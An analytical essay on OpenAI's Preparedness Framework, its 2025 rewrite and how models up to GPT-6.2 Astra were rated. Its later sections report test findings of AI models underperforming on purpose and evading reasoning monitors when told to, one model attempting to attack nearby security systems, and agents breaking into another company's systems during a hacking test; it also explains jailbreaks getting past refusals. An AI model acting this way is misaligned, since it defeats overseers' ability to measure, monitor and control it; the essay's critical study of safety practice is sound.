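The most specific accusation came from Steven Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, according to Lawfare's profile of him. He accused the company of breaking its promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. For biology, this would mean training a copy of the model to be as good as possible at weapons-related work.

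In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler praised the promise as the strongest any AI company had made. But Adler reviewed OpenAI's public reports and found it unclear whether the company was keeping it. A commenter who had worked on early tests of this kind in 2022 recalled warning colleagues that the effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it.

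OpenAI did test versions of o1 and deep research without the usual safety training. These versions refuse fewer requests, so testers can see more of what the models can do, but removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything new about pathogens. Adler was asking OpenAI to also train the models to excel at the dangerous task.

The system cards leave some doubt about whether OpenAI took that step. In the o1 card, OpenAI listed "custom model training" among the methods it tried "where relevant", without saying which tests used it. In the equivalent sentence of the deep research card, OpenAI mentioned only custom scaffolding and prompting, though it still wrote that it aimed to use techniques such as custom training. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done the full customised testing only on older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that the o3-mini card included a fine-tuning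 result for GPT-4o on one biological task and none for newer models.

Heidecke replied that no industry standard requires fine-tuning and that OpenAI follows best practice and documents what it does. This does not answer Adler's objection, because Adler was holding OpenAI to its own promise. Outsource Accelerator reported that Adler argued OpenAI should tell the public if it was not keeping its word. When OpenAI dropped the requirement from version 2, Adler welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Fortune (2025) reported. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, Adler also said that removing a promise was better than leaving it in place and not following it.

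Based on public evidence, OpenAI probably fell short of this promise for its newer models. It could have settled the question by publishing results from tests of fine-tuned models, or by saying that it had not run them.

### How wrong would a rating have to be?

OpenAI rated o1 Low on cybersecurity and autonomy, so the model would have breached the deployment limit in either category only if it deserved a High, two levels up. Mowshowitz, who was scathing about the card, thought o1 might deserve Medium in more categories but would have been surprised if it deserved High in any.

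The CBRN ratings left less room for error, and the one most likely to be wrong is deep research's, not o1-preview's. OpenAI documented deep research better, testing the launched version and comparing it with human experts. But by then OpenAI considered its models "on the cusp" of High, so a modest gain from fine-tuning could have changed the rating. None of these critics showed that it would have, and OpenAI published no test of a fine-tuned version of deep research that could rule this out.

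## What replaced the pledge in April 2025, and how have later models been rated?

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the deployment limit with a rule that does not require a model to reach a particular score. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company release a model with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "High" now describes only what the model can do, so a model is still rated High even if it reliably refuses dangerous requests.

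| | Beta framework (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| What a level describes | Risk, before and after mitigation | Ability |
| Categories | CBRN, cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Release | Only at Medium or below after mitigation | At High, once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
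| Further development | Only at High or below after mitigation | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Dangerous releases by rivals | No exception | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions |
| Safety drills | Once a year as the recommended minimum | Lower priority |

OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium because they were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This explanation fits the written rule poorly, since Medium was the highest score that allowed a release, but it fits the practice better, since no model had ever scored above Medium. Outsiders could still learn from the lower levels. When deep research became the first model rated Medium for cybersecurity, readers could see that hacking ability was growing. Under version 2, OpenAI could have reported only that the model was below High.

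### Which dangers OpenAI still tracks

OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability that leads to that harm. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

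OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which one persuasion failed to meet. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to do part of the work but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the old Critical level, which described a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Such a model would seem to threaten severe harm. OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a "research category", its new label for dangers it studies but has not yet set a threshold for.

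OpenAI split up the old autonomy category. Self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, stayed a tracked category because a sudden acceleration could be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to reverse. A model's ability to carry out long plans without direction, and its ability to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown, became research categories because OpenAI considered its understanding of the threats too immature. Nuclear and radiological threats also became a research category. OpenAI argued that it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings, and that anyone building one would still need fissile material and specialised equipment.

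Version 2 also changed the thresholds. In biology, a model is now High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The beta framework also counted a model as High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, but version 2 covers experts only at Critical, and only for "highly dangerous" threats. A model that would let anyone create a known threat has dropped from Critical to High. In cybersecurity, OpenAI lowered the threshold for Critical. A model now has to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" rather than in all software.

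### A model that could help a novice but refuses

Suppose that a model could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and that OpenAI has trained it to refuse.

Under the beta framework, testers would first rate the unprotected model High, then run the same tests on the refusing version, which would score badly because it declined to answer. Deep research's refusing version, for example, scored 0% on one biological test. Refusals alone could therefore lower the rating to Medium and allow the release. But a low score shows only that the model refuses the test questions. Anyone who finds a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round the refusals, can still use the High model.

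OpenAI now calls this method "flawed". Under version 2, the model keeps its High rating, and OpenAI has to write a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways someone could cause severe harm with the model, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. OpenAI can argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy customers have access. It suggests ways to check each argument, such as measuring how much effort expert attackers need to get past the model's refusals, or how quickly staff fix a new jailbreak. OpenAI also specifies the security controls the model needs, including round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits.

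Testing each safeguard separately can reveal weaknesses that testing them all together would miss. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested one model with different safeguards switched on. With full production safeguards, the model refused every request in a test about evading biosecurity screening. But an early version without the classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous content, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

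The new rule is looser about how far OpenAI must reduce risk. The beta framework defined Medium risk in each category, whereas version 2 does not define how much remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decisions, including "accepting any residual risks". The safeguards in the appendix are examples that OpenAI does not promise to use.

The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argued that the new framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI says so little about how sure it must be that safeguards work. If two careful reviewers disagreed about a Safeguards Report, nothing in the framework would settle who was right. The old rule gave a clearer answer, but a model could pass just by refusing the test questions.

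### Internal use, testing and rivals

Version 2 tightened OpenAI's rules on development and internal use. If a model reaches Critical, mitigations that lower its score are no longer enough. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It did not set that standard in 2025, but said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

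Unlike the old deployment limit, version 2 covers significant internal agents. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs protections against its own misaligned actions before large-scale internal use. This requirement is somewhat ambiguous, because OpenAI describes part of the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the requirement does not mention autonomy. For self-improvement, the ability that worried Wasil in 2023, a High rating triggers only security controls.

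OpenAI also promised to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing a model, at least for major releases and with redactions where necessary. It had previously promised only to keep a scorecard.

The new framework's promises about testing are weaker. OpenAI dropped the commitment to test at every doubling of effective compute, and now mentions fine-tuning only as something testers might do if the company planned to release a model's weights. Outside groups test a model's abilities if OpenAI decides the release warrants it, and "when available and feasible". OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep pace. Experts would check those results through slower "deep dives". Continuous attempts to break the safeguards would replace safety drills.

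The clause on rivals is new. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, because the world would already be more dangerous and its safeguards could do less about it. The company must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
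- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The requirement of public acknowledgement, which is in line with METR's 2023 advice, is a real constraint. The condition about overall risk is weaker, because the more a rival's model already helps people do dangerous things, the less harm OpenAI adds by relaxing its safeguards. Even if OpenAI never invokes the clause, the Safety Advisory Group takes rivals' models into account when it assesses the safeguards on any High model.

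### From below High to Critical

OpenAI rated its first models under version 2, o3 and o4-mini, below High. Later releases crossed the thresholds one category at a time.

| Release | Date | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High in every category |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | First release treated as High in biology and chemistry |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | First release treated as High in cybersecurity |
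| GPT-5.6 family | July 2026 | High in both, below High in self-improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | First Critical rating, in cybersecurity |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | First public release rated High in self-improvement |

ChatGPT agent can browse the web and run code for a user. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI said it had decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, less than five months after it rated deep research Medium. It did the same with GPT-5. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to web pages, records OpenAI's explanation that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but preferred to take a precautionary approach.

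The new rule made it easier for OpenAI to give a precautionary High rating. Under the beta framework, that rating would have blocked the release until OpenAI could justify a lower score after mitigation. Under version 2, the company could accept the rating, add safeguards and launch. This is a point in favour of the change, because it gives OpenAI less reason to argue a rating down.

OpenAI first gave a High rating in cybersecurity in February 2026, to its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). A month later, it applied the same level of protection to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). By July, it was treating even the smallest of its three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

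### Astra and the rule on halting development

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

The evidence for Astra's rating was much more direct than the hacking contest results behind deep research's. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system. In another test, which OpenAI built from 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra found and used two others that nobody had reported.

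On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, but it did not stop all work on the model. It had separately paused some training for two weeks after its agents, during a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

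Whether this satisfied the rule depends on what counts as specifying safeguards to a Critical standard. OpenAI can fairly say that it had not settled the rating in early August, and that it restarted the large run only once new requirements were in place. But it had expected to update the framework before reaching Critical. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the Preparedness Framework link still led to the April 2025 announcement, so the company apparently reached Critical without making that update. OpenAI described the safeguards for this model, which is less useful to outsiders than a standard published in advance.

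OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring add protection against the rest. But version 2 gives no figure that an outsider could use to judge whether 91.5%, or any result for the combined safeguards, is enough.

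OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack nearby security systems when given very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

That card also reports that when testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it, and that it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. These monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, are one of OpenAI's safeguards. Deliberate underperformance would also make the ratings less reliable. Under Version 2, testers should either overcome it or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. OpenAI instructed the model to evade oversight in these tests, so the results don't show that it does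 so unprompted.

### High for self-improvement

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra High in self-improvement.

A High model helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. A Critical model would be a superhuman research scientist, or would speed up progress fivefold for several months. At that pace, an advance like the one from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks.

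OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it had released externally at High, so an internal model may have reached that rating earlier. In September, when none of its public models was rated High, the company said its AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). The amount of work is weak evidence of its quality, but it suggests that OpenAI was at least close to the threshold by then.

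Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI for admitting the High rating. He did not expect the company's extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough "if it mattered most". He also doubted that the models should be rated Critical in biology, but was not confident, partly because he worried they might be underperforming on purpose.

### The framework and the law

Version 2 still appears to be in force. The evidence includes the link in the September post and OpenAI's definition of Critical for Astra, which matches the one from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

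It wrote this when announcing a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. This document is OpenAI's official safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of the framework the company maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is therefore not part of the document OpenAI presents as its compliance with these laws.

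The legal framework overlaps a good deal with version 2. For cybersecurity and biology, it has three tiers, and the upper two closely follow version 2's High and Critical. In biology, the lowest tier covers roughly what used to be Low and Medium. But the legal framework counts much smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

It also brings back part of what OpenAI removed in 2025. Its four risk categories are cyberattacks, CBRN threats, loss of control over a model, and "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and still prefers to monitor for it after release instead of testing models beforehand.
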